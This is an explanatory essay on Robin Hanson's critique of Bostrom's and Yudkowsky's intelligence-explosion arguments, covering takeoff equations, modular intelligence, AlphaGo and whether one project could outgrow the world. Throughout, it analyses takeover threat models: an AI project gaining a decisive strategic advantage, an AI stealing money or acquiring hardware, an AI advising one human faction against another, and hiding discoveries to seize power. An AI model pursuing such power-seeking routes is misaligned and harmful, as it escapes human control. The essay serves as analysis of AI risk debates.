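# Robin Hanson's "I Still Don't Get Foom" and his critique of Bostrom's intelligence explosion

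## Bostrom's model of takeoff and the part Hanson disputes

"I Still Don't Get Foom" is a 2014 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, written in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year. Hanson's main question is how a single small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world combined. He thinks it plausible that machines will eventually outperform people at nearly every mental task. But he doubts there will be what he calls a local explosion, or "foom", in which one AI project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and within a short time, such as weeks, becomes able to take over the world.

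Hanson credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once blogged with him at Overcoming Bias. The two argued there at length in late 2008, mainly over whether an AI that improves its own software would quickly overtake everyone else. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange as a book. Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, later found that Bostrom's 300-page book hardly addressed his old objection. Of the few dozen reviews he read, only two mentioned it. He ends his post by asking readers what he is missing.

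### Bostrom's equation

In Bostrom's model, takeoff starts when a machine reaches the human baseline, the effective ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. The machine reaches the civilization baseline when it matches all of humanity combined, and takeoff ends far above that, at "strong superintelligence". Along the way, the machine may pass the crossover, after which its further improvement comes more from its own work than from the work of others. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

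To think about speed, Bostrom divides one quantity by another:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system, the project's staff, and the rest of the world, to the extent that the project can use its work. At crossover, the system begins to contribute more than the other two sources combined.

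The outcome depends on how O and R change as I grows. Suppose I starts at 1 and k is a constant 18 months. If effort and recalcitrance both stay fixed, with O = 1 and R = k, then I grows linearly, as I = 1 + t/k. If the system instead does all the work and applies its full intelligence to it, then O = I. With recalcitrance still fixed, dI/dt = I/k, so I grows exponentially, as I = e^(t/k).

If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, so that R = k/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I²/k. Dividing by I² and integrating gives 1/I = 1 − t/k, or I = k/(k − t), which goes to infinity at t = k. With k = 18 months, the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit inside 18 months.

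| Months elapsed | Fixed effort, fixed recalcitrance | Effort equal to I, fixed recalcitrance | Effort equal to I, recalcitrance falling as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 13.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 17 | 1.94 | 2.57 | 18 |
| 18 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

Bostrom's own example also diverges at 18 months, but the derivation is slightly different. He supposes that outsiders supply a constant effort c, under which the system doubles every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law (the long-run growth in computing power per dollar) combined with better software. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so Bostrom assumes that it does, and that it continues to do so after crossover. The outsiders also keep working, which gives dI/dt = (c + I)I. From crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes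 just under 18.

Bostrom's example therefore assumes that recalcitrance falls. He bases this on a generous reading of Moore's law, because spending on chip factories and engineers rose throughout the period. He concedes in an endnote that hardware progress per unit of effort was slower than Moore's law suggests, though he thinks software gains may make up the difference.

Bostrom offers both his exponential and his hyperbolic scenario only as illustrations, and notes that physical limits would stop the curve before infinity. This caveat bears on the computer scientist Ernest Davis's criticism that the book treats intelligence as a single and potentially infinite number. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom's case requires neither assumption. One can replace intelligence with "programming ability" and ask whether better programmers will build still better programmers.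 That is a reasonable defence of the equations as a way of sorting possibilities, but it means that Bostrom's case depends entirely on his reasons for expecting O to rise and R to stay low near the human baseline.

### Why Bostrom expects speed

Bostrom's main point about recalcitrance is that a machine may reach human level before it has drawn on large reserves of hardware and written knowledge. If the first such program runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would multiply its computing power by thousands, although a program that already fills a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. To illustrate the reserve of written knowledge, Bostrom imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads as fast as TextRunner, a research system that processed 500 million web pages. It would absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

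Bostrom adds that programmers might miss one key insight for a long time while solving everything else. Once somebody found it, the system could leap from below human level to far above it. People may also misjudge how near such a leap is. Following Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggests that the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks vast to us but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so a machine that had looked merely stupid for years could cross it in a month or so.

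Optimization power, meanwhile, should grow. Before crossover, people supply most of it, and a promising system will attract more researchers and money. After crossover, each gain in the system's ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he admits that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve well.

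Bostrom expects a single winner because of how fast he thinks takeoff will be. Rival projects tend to run months or years apart, so the first to enter a takeoff lasting days would finish before the next one began. A moderate takeoff could produce one winner or several, but a leader that passes crossover first will pull further ahead as its growth speeds up. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.

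### Would the reserves still be there?

In October 2014, a reading group on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk, reached the chapter that contains this argument. The group's discussion post, *Superintelligence 6*, breaks the argument into ten steps. It identifies one step as the most controversial, the claim that heavy effort on a system with low recalcitrance will either produce explosive growth by itself or soon reach the crossover.

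An example in the post shows how far off crossover can be. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback effect. Google's products would have to take over far more of its staff's work before they supplied most of the company's inputs.

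One commenter in the discussion questioned whether the reserves would still be untapped when the machine reached human level. A machine that reads with human understanding at enormous speed, the commenter argued, would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the project will have bought it earlier. The reserves would yield a huge jump only if the machine appeared fully formed at human level, having used none of them.

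Another participant looked for ways around this. One possibility was that machines below human level might be unable to use text at all and then gain the ability suddenly, though the participant admitted that the suddenness would need explaining. Another was that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more computers, which would help nine hackers in a basement but hardly a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A defender of Bostrom answered that a machine that already has superhuman speed and memory will surpass people as soon as its quality of thought equals theirs. That may well be true, but such a machine would have been useful and conspicuous well before then, and its makers and their competitors would have had every reason to exploit it.

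The objection is strongest against the arguments from hardware and content, especially when the leading project is large. It does not apply to the argument from a late insight, because nobody can exploit an idea before having it. Commenters criticized that argument on other grounds, saying that insights that complete a large system all at once seem rare and that one could tell the same story about any technology. Bostrom shows that such an insight is possible but gives little reason to think it likely.

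In the discussion, one commenter also questioned the rise in optimization power, arguing that many projects attract sudden interest and money without growing to rival the whole world as a source of their own inputs. To show that AI would differ, Bostrom would have needed to estimate how much effort he expects and where crossover lies, but he gives numbers for these only in his illustrations.

### Hanson's note of 5 November

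About two weeks after that discussion, Hanson added a paragraph to his post. He praised the book's analysis of what would follow from foom and how to respond to it, but wrote that Bostrom "simply doesn't" give an argument for expecting foom. In Hanson's view, Bostrom lists a few factors that make foom more or less likely but otherwise assumes that his readers already take it seriously.

The note is unfair if read literally, because Bostrom argues for his view of takeoff and doesn't just assume it. He spends a chapter arguing that takeoff will probably be fast or moderate, and part of the next arguing that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely. The argument has gaps, but it is explicit enough that a reading group could lay it out in ten steps and dispute them.

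Hanson also makes Bostrom sound surer than he is. The post quotes him as asserting that an intelligence explosion encourages a winner-take-all dynamic, but in the book those words describe the second of two cases, and no such dynamic arises in the first. The reading group's later post, *Superintelligence 28*, keeps the claim conditional when it summarises the same page. It also includes a comment by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who observes that many of Bostrom's proposals for collaboration depend on low recalcitrance, which "isn't obvious". Bostrom also does not commit himself to a takeoff within weeks, since his moderate takeoff can last years.

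Yet Hanson is right that Bostrom does not show that one system would improve faster than everything the rest of the world is improving at the same time. Bostrom's chapter on speed follows a single system as it passes two baselines, both fixed at their 2014 level. Hanson took the flat lines in Bostrom's graph as a sign that the project shares nothing and that outside tools barely improve, but Bostrom only stipulated that the baselines stay fixed. Fixing them still obscures the comparison Hanson cares about, because a machine equal to the humanity of 2014 has not necessarily caught up with the humanity of its own day, which may have excellent machines too. Bostrom does compare the project's staff with the outside world, but only as contributors to this one system. His remarks on secrecy and on how hard followers may find it to copy a leader are relevant to whether the system would outpace the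 rest of the world, but they are brief given how much of his argument rests on them.

### Slow for everyone, or fast for everyone

Hanson's objection differs from the more common one, that machines will prove hard to improve. Benthall (2015) makes that case in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, the two I's cancel and growth becomes linear. Even if recalcitrance rises only with the square root of I, growth is quadratic instead of exponential. Benthall wrongly states that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom's book discusses diminishing returns and holds that a fast takeoff could still happen if recalcitrance rose moderately. The algebra also describes only the shape of the growth curve, and even linear growth could be fast if k is small enough.

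Benthall then asks how an agent could get better at prediction, a skill that most others depend on. It could compute more accurately until its calculations were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better prior beliefs (the expectations it holds before seeing any data), because only data could show which ones are better. It can also gather more data, though how hard that is depends on its surroundings. Rewriting its own code would therefore improve its predictions only to a limited extent. But Benthall does not estimate how far below these limits a human-level machine would start, so his argument gives little indication of how much it could improve. He calls the argument less than decisive, and he leaves open gains from hardware and data, two of the reserves on which Bostrom relies.

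Hanson never uses the word "recalcitrance", but in Bostrom's terms, his objection doesn't depend on how steeply recalcitrance falls, as long as it falls for everyone. Better software makes it easier to write software both inside and outside the project, so the whole world speeds up and the project's share of it stays about the same. To pull ahead, the project would need an unusually large gap between its rate of improvement and the world's. Hanson sees no source for such a gap, partly because he thinks intelligence consists of a great many separate skills, with no one place to improve them all.

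Hanson accepts that the economy could grow much faster than it does now. In 1998 he modelled an economy in which computers could run brain emulations (software copies of particular human brains, which he calls "ems") in place of skilled workers, and found that world output might double in months. "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 post, puts the current doubling time at fifteen years. He allows there that ems could bring a sudden gain, since an emulation that almost works is of little use, but he sets them aside to concentrate on ordinary software. Nothing in the post rules out a worldwide takeoff lasting months or years. Hanson denies that one project could keep such growth to itself and go from a tiny share of the world's resources to control of the world. *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group, describes him as perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that many powers,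 rather than one, will emerge from the transition.

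## Is intelligence one thing or many separate abilities?

If a machine's intelligence came from a single mechanism, a team that improved the mechanism would improve everything the machine does. Hanson thinks that no such mechanism exists, and this is his first reason for doubting that one project could pull ahead. His argument in the 2014 post runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks.
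2. Most mental tasks call on many modules, which are parts of a brain or program that each do a fairly narrow job.
3. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks therefore probably needs thousands of good modules, and so does a system that innovates well across that range.
4. A system's architecture, the overall design that organizes its modules, usually matters much less than getting the details of the modules right.
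5. So there is no single place to improve intelligence, and a small project cannot improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else does.

After the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general might be. He doubted they would be very large or powerful, because in his time as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture beat another by a huge margin, and he thought researchers mostly rediscovered older designs.

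Modules are also fragile. Code that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one, so programmers spend much of their time building new modules that closely resemble old ones. Hanson doesn't think a team could avoid this work by specializing in the theory of learning, since it would have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In notes on Hanson's views, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) adds that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them.

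Hanson illustrates the argument with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop and brandishes it in the town square until everyone submits. The picture is silly because industry took thousands of inventions and needs thousands of people in thousands of places to run it.

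The analogy illustrates Hanson's conclusion but gives no separate reason to accept it, because it works only if intelligence resembles industry. A commenter under the post preferred the example of the shipping container. Malcom McLean made the box the unit of transport without inventing any ships, trucks or ports, and world trade reorganized around it. The example is stronger evidence against Hanson's claim about architecture than against his doubts about a single winner, because this architectural change had enormous effects but other shipping companies adopted containers too.

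Hanson generalized the argument in a 2014 follow-up post, *Irreducible Detail*. He writes that in several fields, theory itself indicates that no simple general method will ever predict the details. Thermodynamics makes precise information about a physical state hard to get. The ability to forecast the returns of particular assets would be so valuable that few people can often have it. Nobody expects a general way to break all codes, so codebreakers have to know many specific things about codes. Hanson adds intelligence to this list, arguing that brains and software both get their power from many tools that are not fully general. There may therefore be no grand theory of intelligence that would give its first discoverer an overwhelming advantage.

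Intelligence fits less well on the list than the other entries. Thermodynamics explains why no method can predict molecular detail with little effort, whereas Hanson's case about intelligence rests only on an observation about the brains and programs that exist so far. Even if useful knowledge consists of detail that no theory can compress, a machine might learn that detail from data, without programmers entering it piece by piece.

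### A common factor from independent modules

In IQ testing, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a common factor called g. This looks like evidence for a single underlying ability and against the modular view. Hanson responds in a single parenthetical remark that a common factor would appear even if the modules varied independently of one another.

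A small example shows that he is right. Suppose everyone's brain has 100 modules, whose quality varies from person to person independently and with the same variance, σ². Each task draws on 50 modules picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their quality. Two tasks then share 50 × 50/100 = 25 modules on average. Only the shared modules make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is about

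25σ² / 50σ² = 0.5

With ten such tasks, one statistical factor would account for about 55% of the variation in scores, even though the modules are unrelated.

So g does not prove that people have a single general faculty. It doesn't prove that brains work the way Hanson suggests either, because a single general ability that accounted for half the variance in every score would produce the same correlation of 0.5. The example also depends on tasks sharing many modules. If each task used only 10 of the 100 modules, two tasks would share one module on average, and the correlation would drop to 0.1.

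The same arithmetic shows how Hanson's conclusion could fail. Scores on a task have a standard deviation of √50 × σ, or about 7σ. Raising one module by σ therefore raises a task that uses it by only a seventh of a standard deviation, which supports Hanson's point that improving any one module gains little. But raising all 100 modules by a seventh of σ would raise every task by a full standard deviation. A project with a process that made all its modules slightly better could therefore advance on every task at once, much faster than one that perfected its modules one at a time. Whether such a process exists matters more to Hanson's conclusion than the number of modules.

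### Humans and chimpanzees

Hanson listed fifteen reasons to think a local explosion unlikely in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016), MIRI's former director, reprinted the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several of the reasons restate the module argument. Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, and that new proposals were becoming rarer. He compared brains to ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies, in which many capable details matter more than the overall design. He also repeated his explanation of the common IQ factor, this time citing a 2012 study by Hampshire and colleagues. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his blunt assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

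Other items on the list respond to one of Yudkowsky's main pieces of evidence. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky concludes that humans have some architectural improvement that matters a great deal. Hanson replies that the brains differ only modestly, and that the difference at first let humans innovate faster without directly making them better at tasks. He argues that humans then beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Cultural sharing probably has a threshold, because knowledge accumulates only once a species can pass it on reliably, so a small change in the brain could have had very large effects. Hanson adds that humans are still bad at most mental tasks their ancestors didn't need.

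In one of their debates, Yudkowsky argued that other animals had a head start of millions of years and still lost to humans because they lacked the architecture for building up knowledge as humans do. Hanson put more weight on the knowledge itself. He imagined a group of people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest, and said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has far more accumulated knowledge.

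The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling, but less so after looking into the details. He told Yudkowsky that humans rose so quickly partly because of a sharp cultural shift that will not recur when people train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages humans lacked, such as the option of running more of it.

Hanson's account of culture seems plausible, and if it is right, the leap from ape to human was a one-time gain. But the account is in tension with his claim that architecture matters little, because he also holds that a modest change in brain design took one species past a threshold and let it dominate the planet. He needs a further reason to think that no comparable threshold lies ahead for machines.

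### Do abilities improve together?

Bostrom's defenders can accept much of this because his argument also works if "intelligence" is replaced with "programming ability", as MIRI told Davis. That version comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who adds that any reasoning abilities that correlate with programming will improve along with it. Bostrom notes that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions. MIRI expects advanced AI to be strong in some domains and weak in others, and sees no obvious reason why machines should have a common factor as informative as g.

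This answers Davis but only partly answers Hanson, who also thinks that "intelligence" just names an average. Hanson and Bostrom's defenders disagree about whether a gain in programming ability would carry over to everything else. Chalmers assumes that it would. MIRI lists this among five questions that Bostrom's case depends on, but does not argue for an answer, and concedes in a footnote that programming may itself consist of several abilities. That helps Hanson, who thinks that innovating across many fields takes as many good modules as working in them.

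A commenter on LessWrong argued that machine abilities would probably arrive together, because humans never evolved separate modules for theoretical physics, chemistry or computer science. Those skills came as by-products of other capacities, so a machine that matched people at chemistry would probably match them at mechanical engineering at about the same time.

Another commenter defended modules by comparing them to tools in a toolbox. Each tool does one narrow job, and a carpenter can combine them to build a wardrobe or a chest of drawers without needing a special tool for building wardrobes. This is a good defence of modules, but it weakens part of Hanson's argument. If chemistry and engineering use the same tools, a project doesn't need a separate set for each industry, and adding a few missing tools might suddenly enable it to do many jobs.

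### The argument over Go

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that recent progress in Go had confirmed his side of his debate with Hanson. Hanson replied that a small, secretive team can often innovate well in one of its firm's products, but that most value still comes from many small innovations.

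They resumed the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and had first trained on expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, with no handcrafted features or human games. It learned which moves were likely to win by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days, and it became the strongest version yet while running on four TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips.

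Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to hinder rapid gains, yet DeepMind discarded centuries of Go theory and got a better player. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from a broad market, but DeepMind needed very few. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

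Yudkowsky also conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. If Hanson's reply was that the wider world contains facts that are much harder to learn, Yudkowsky wanted him to write that assumption down, because the world would be in grave danger if it proved false.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks in many fields, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Architecture can matter a great deal within such a tool, but people solve most problems by combining tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. Adding one more simple tool did not show that the next would be the last one needed. Hanson granted that if a few simple tools were enough for nearly all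 work, the team that found the last one might foom. He disagreed with that view but admitted that neither side could easily prove its case.

Hanson was right that success at Go reveals little about the breadth of skills in an economy, but he was too dismissive. As one commenter pointed out, AlphaGo Zero replaced a combination of parts with a simpler design that performed better, so it was more than an additional tool. Similar networks had also recently transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games.

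Hanson replied that the most important evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turn out to be. At the time, the human brain was the only system with human breadth of ability. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson's view said more specifically that a long run of AI systems gaining ability without gaining complexity would strongly favor Yudkowsky's view.

### One network, many skills

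Something close to that has since happened. Developers train a language model to predict text and then refine it with feedback. The same model can write software, translate, and answer questions about chemistry or law, without a separately built module for each subject. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models that beat more specialized programs by using a simple standard design and a great deal of computing power.

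This is strong evidence against the idea that people must build the modules by hand. Hanson had been sympathetic to that idea. In 2008 he spoke well of Cyc, a project to type common knowledge into a database as logical statements, and agreed with its founder that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought almost all of Cyc was bogus.

In 2023, a LessWrong contributor scored the predictions Hanson and Yudkowsky made between 2008 and 2013. Yudkowsky did much better on Cyc. Hanson did better on computing power, because he had expected AI to succeed when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, while Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson also did better on whether AI projects could use one another's work. Overall, he scored slightly higher.

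The contributor found the questions closest to the module argument hard to score. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. They are also simple in design and broad in ability. Yudkowsky later said he had leaned toward that view in the debate, but the contributor searched the text and found no clear prediction. Readers also disagreed about how GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The contributor cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had credited a hundred small changes, while a commenter attributed most of the gain to extra computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

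Current models' abilities are still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's coding agents worked on AI research from 1 August to 18 October, they succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures are only weak evidence for Hanson's view that abilities are separate, because a mind with a single general ability would also do better on easier tasks. Stronger evidence would be successive models improving at one kind of task but not at another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that favour a single general ability instead. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from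 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This evidence is also inconclusive, because tasks of different lengths may require much the same skills, and because OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they ask the agents to do.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) defend the pluralist view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and is social by nature, and that a single mind almost certainly won't bootstrap itself to godlike power. Part of their evidence comes from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing resembles a debate in which several points of view question and correct each other. When the researchers amplified this conversational style, they found that it helped to explain the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.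 Developers had not asked for the style, and it grows stronger when training rewards a model only for correct answers.

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow like a city, a comparison Hanson also makes. But the debate they describe takes place inside one model and came out of one training process. A company that owns the model owns all the participants and can run as many copies as its computers allow. An intelligence made up of many participants can therefore still belong to a single project.

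Hanson was right that broad competence rests on a mass of detail. A large language model stores that detail in billions of numbers or more, and nobody has found a short theory that could replace them. He was wrong about where the detail would come from, because a general learning method can acquire it without a market of specialists supplying the parts. Yudkowsky had more faith in such methods, but he expected them to come mainly from deep insights and to run on modest hardware. Developers actually needed vast computing power and much of what humanity has written.

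Neither man's full picture is right, then, but the last step of the module argument fails as Hanson stated it in 2014. Training acts on all of a network's skills together, like the process in the arithmetic example that raises 100 modules at once, so there is a place to improve intelligence. A company that finds a better training method, better data or more computing power can improve most of what its model does. But its competitors train their models in much the same way and can look for improvements in the same place.

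## Could one project outgrow the rest of the world?

Hanson's second argument is that a small project can take over the world only by growing faster than everyone else, and everyone else is also innovating as fast as they can. This argument would hold even if intelligence were a single thing that could be improved in one place.

Let S be the project's capacity divided by that of the rest of the world. Then

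growth rate of S = project's growth rate − world's growth rate

Anything that adds the same amount to both rates, such as better software that everyone can use, cancels out.

Hanson gives no figure for the "tiny fraction" of world resources the project starts with, so these numbers are only illustrative. A project with 1/10,000 of the world's capacity must double about 13.3 times to match it. To do that in four weeks, it must double every 2.1 days, about 2,600 times as fast as an economy that doubles every 15 years.

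A faster world economy would make that multiple smaller but would not make the task easier. If world output doubled every month, as it might in Hanson's economy of brain emulations, the project would need about 14.2 doublings in the four weeks. That is only about 15 times the world's pace, but the project would still have to double 13.3 more times than the world does.

### Does a takeover require parity?

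Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a similar calculation in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's post on decisive strategic advantage. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

A commenter objected that the project wouldn't need half the world economy, since it might only have to overpower the main armies or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize other people's.

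Another participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men. Others pointed out that European diseases and local allies were major reasons they succeeded. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could find allies too, by advising one human faction against another.

The objection is sound, since conquerors have often been poorer than the people they conquered. But even if 1% of the world's capacity were enough for a takeover, the project would still have to double 6.6 times in four weeks, or once every 4.2 days.

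Christiano also described an exception to the arithmetic. If AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had thought, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90% without the company growing at all. Nearly everyone would have to have misjudged the value of what the company owned. Christiano thought this was unlikely, and that clearer communication could make it even less likely.

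### Selling discoveries or hiding them

A project that makes a discovery can sell it and use the money for more research, but its customers then improve too, which raises the world's growth rate along with the project's. If the project hides the discovery, nobody else can build on it, but the project has to pay for staff and computers in some other way. Hanson thinks a small project that kept its discoveries secret would lose growth it needed. In the 2008 debate, he asked Yudkowsky why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to others, and why even an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade.

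Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report written before Hanson's post, answered with an extreme case. If a simple trick led to superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, its discoverer would do better to keep quiet for five seconds than to sell the trick for a billion dollars. Yudkowsky didn't find this scenario plausible, but it shows when secrecy is better than selling. Stephen King sells his novels because he would gain little by keeping them to himself. An AI project would keep a discovery secret if it could quickly use it to become much more powerful on its own.

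*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) revived the question, and a middle course came up afterwards. A company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a project with a rich backer could do without sales for years, and cited DeepMind's heavy losses under its parent company. Christiano replied that a project without sales would have less money for research than competitors with them. Kokotajlo came to accept that in a very fast-growing economy, backers who gave up revenue would soon be poor compared with everyone else.

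Today's leading AI companies take a middle course that considerably weakens Hanson's dilemma. They earn money from their models while keeping the inner workings secret. They still can't avoid all spillover, because the models help their customers work faster, and some of those customers build AI.

### Feedback inside one system

Yudkowsky expects foom mainly because an AI could use its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent still. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1.

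Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent number, k, would be for investments in intelligence. If each improvement makes the next one much harder, k is below 1 and progress fizzles. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to steady growth across the whole economy, a view he tentatively attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the first system to reach this point races ahead by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

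He argues that past economic growth is a poor guide to which case applies. People invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent improvements to itself.

That is a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than human institutions have, but it doesn't explain why one AI would improve faster than all the others, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate question. He argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Our ancestors, by contrast, left the chimpanzees behind because the genes that improved their brains never spread to chimpanzees.

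Hanson expects AI projects to be like countries, whereas Yudkowsky leaned towards thinking they would be like species, mostly because he expected very large returns on reinvestment. He also thought the AI designs of 2013 were so different that one system could hardly use another's improvements. Under those conditions, he thought a seven-day lead might be enough for one project to outgrow the rest. But he respected Hanson's argument that designs would become more alike, and said he took Hanson's picture more seriously because open-source chess programs had improved faster through shared ideas.

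Hanson judged this point better. The main language models now have similar designs, and researchers can often apply an idea from one to another. Grace pointed out another problem for Yudkowsky's side. Before crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. The project would then enter the explosive phase without a large lead.

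### What a three-month lead is worth

Bostrom appears never to have replied directly to Hanson's post. His closest answer is the argument in his book that rival projects tend to be months or years apart, so even a modest lead could decide the outcome.

Suppose one project is three months behind the leader. If ability doubles every three months, the leader is twice as able as the follower. If ability doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as able, because three months contain 13 doublings. But this assumes the follower stays three months behind, and the lag shrinks if imitators speed up along with the leader.

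| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage if the lag stays at three months | Lag if the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 2 | Three months |
| Month | 8 | One month |
| Week | About 8,000 | One week |

In the middle column, the follower reaches each stage three months after the leader and gets no help from the leader's progress. In the right-hand column, whatever speeds up the leader speeds up the follower on the same day. Bostrom's argument depends on something close to the middle column, and Hanson in effect objects that the right-hand column is more realistic.

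Kokotajlo originally overlooked this distinction. He argued that during the industrial era, a 30-year technological lead was enough to dominate the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and companies often have leads of that size. Later, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called this a big mistake, because a lead measured in years shrinks automatically when everyone speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead while the world moves ten times faster is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

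He compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. The wind stands for public discoveries that every project can use.

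Kokotajlo did not entirely give up his conclusion. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also imagined a company gaining control of a government through lobbying and political activism rather than war. Both possibilities are more plausible than the original picture of foom, but the first no longer involves a small project, and in the second the company doesn't have to outproduce the world.

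Spying and copying could shorten the lag further. Bostrom thought that even a follower with a close view of the leader's work might need months to change its approach. A participant in the reading group asked why a follower who had the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the follower might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's computers. These delays seem likely to last weeks or months, which is long enough to matter if ability doubles every week.

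### How long each round of improvement takes

Fermi's reactor also shows that k alone does not determine speed. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The reactor needed the small share of neutrons that emerged with a delay to keep k above 1. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

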